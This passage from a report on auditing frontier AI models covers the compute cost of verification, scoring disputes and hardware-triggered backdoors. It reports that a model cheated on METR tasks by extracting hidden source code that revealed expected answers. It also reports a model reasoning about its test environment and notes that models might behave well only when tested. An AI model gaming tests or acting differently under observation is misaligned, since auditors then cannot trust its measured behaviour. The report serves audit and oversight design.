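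Cankaya estimates the number of processors needed to check a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Checking 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would take about three large server processors before accounting for emulation, which multiplies the number by at least ten, to about 30. The highest estimate, for 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, is 275 processors before emulation and nearly 3,000 with it. A government could afford either, but a small nonprofit might struggle to afford the larger number.

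### Rounding compared with other threats to an audit

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much larger other problems can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

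| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. In the earlier example, rounding changed the refusal rate by only about half a percentage point. Exact recomputation would have reproduced all of METR's runs, but it would not have settled how to score them.

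Pape and colleagues compared inference engines and found that undisclosed settings matter more than rounding. An outside result can also differ from the developer's own. Digital Today reports that CAISI's results put DeepSeek V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, which did not match the company's announcement. To explain such a gap, an auditor needs the developer's prompts, scoring rules and choice of benchmarks, and cannot recover any of these by recomputing answers. Even an evaluator who sees such details may not be free to publish them. Sato, a METR staff member, says that the public version of METR's GPT-5 evaluation left out details of an "assurance checklist", although no redaction affected the conclusions.

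Deception is harder to check for, because a model might behave better when it is being tested. In an interview for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. If a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test, an exact replay would show the same good behaviour. An auditor needs records from ordinary use to find out how the model behaves outside tests.

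*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that could withstand deception. According to Fortune (2026), today's outside evaluations resemble the lowest level, where the auditor mostly trusts the developer's account of what is running and rounding matters little. Rounding becomes important at the highest level, where a government could blame it for a suspicious mismatch. Recording the five facts takes little effort and would remove most of that excuse, so developers have reason to start before anyone demands it.

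Hardware differences can also be a direct security problem. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* that someone can deliberately alter an image classifier so that it classifies the same image differently on different chips. An auditor who doesn't fully trust a developer should therefore run at least some tests on the same kinds of chip the developer uses to serve the public.
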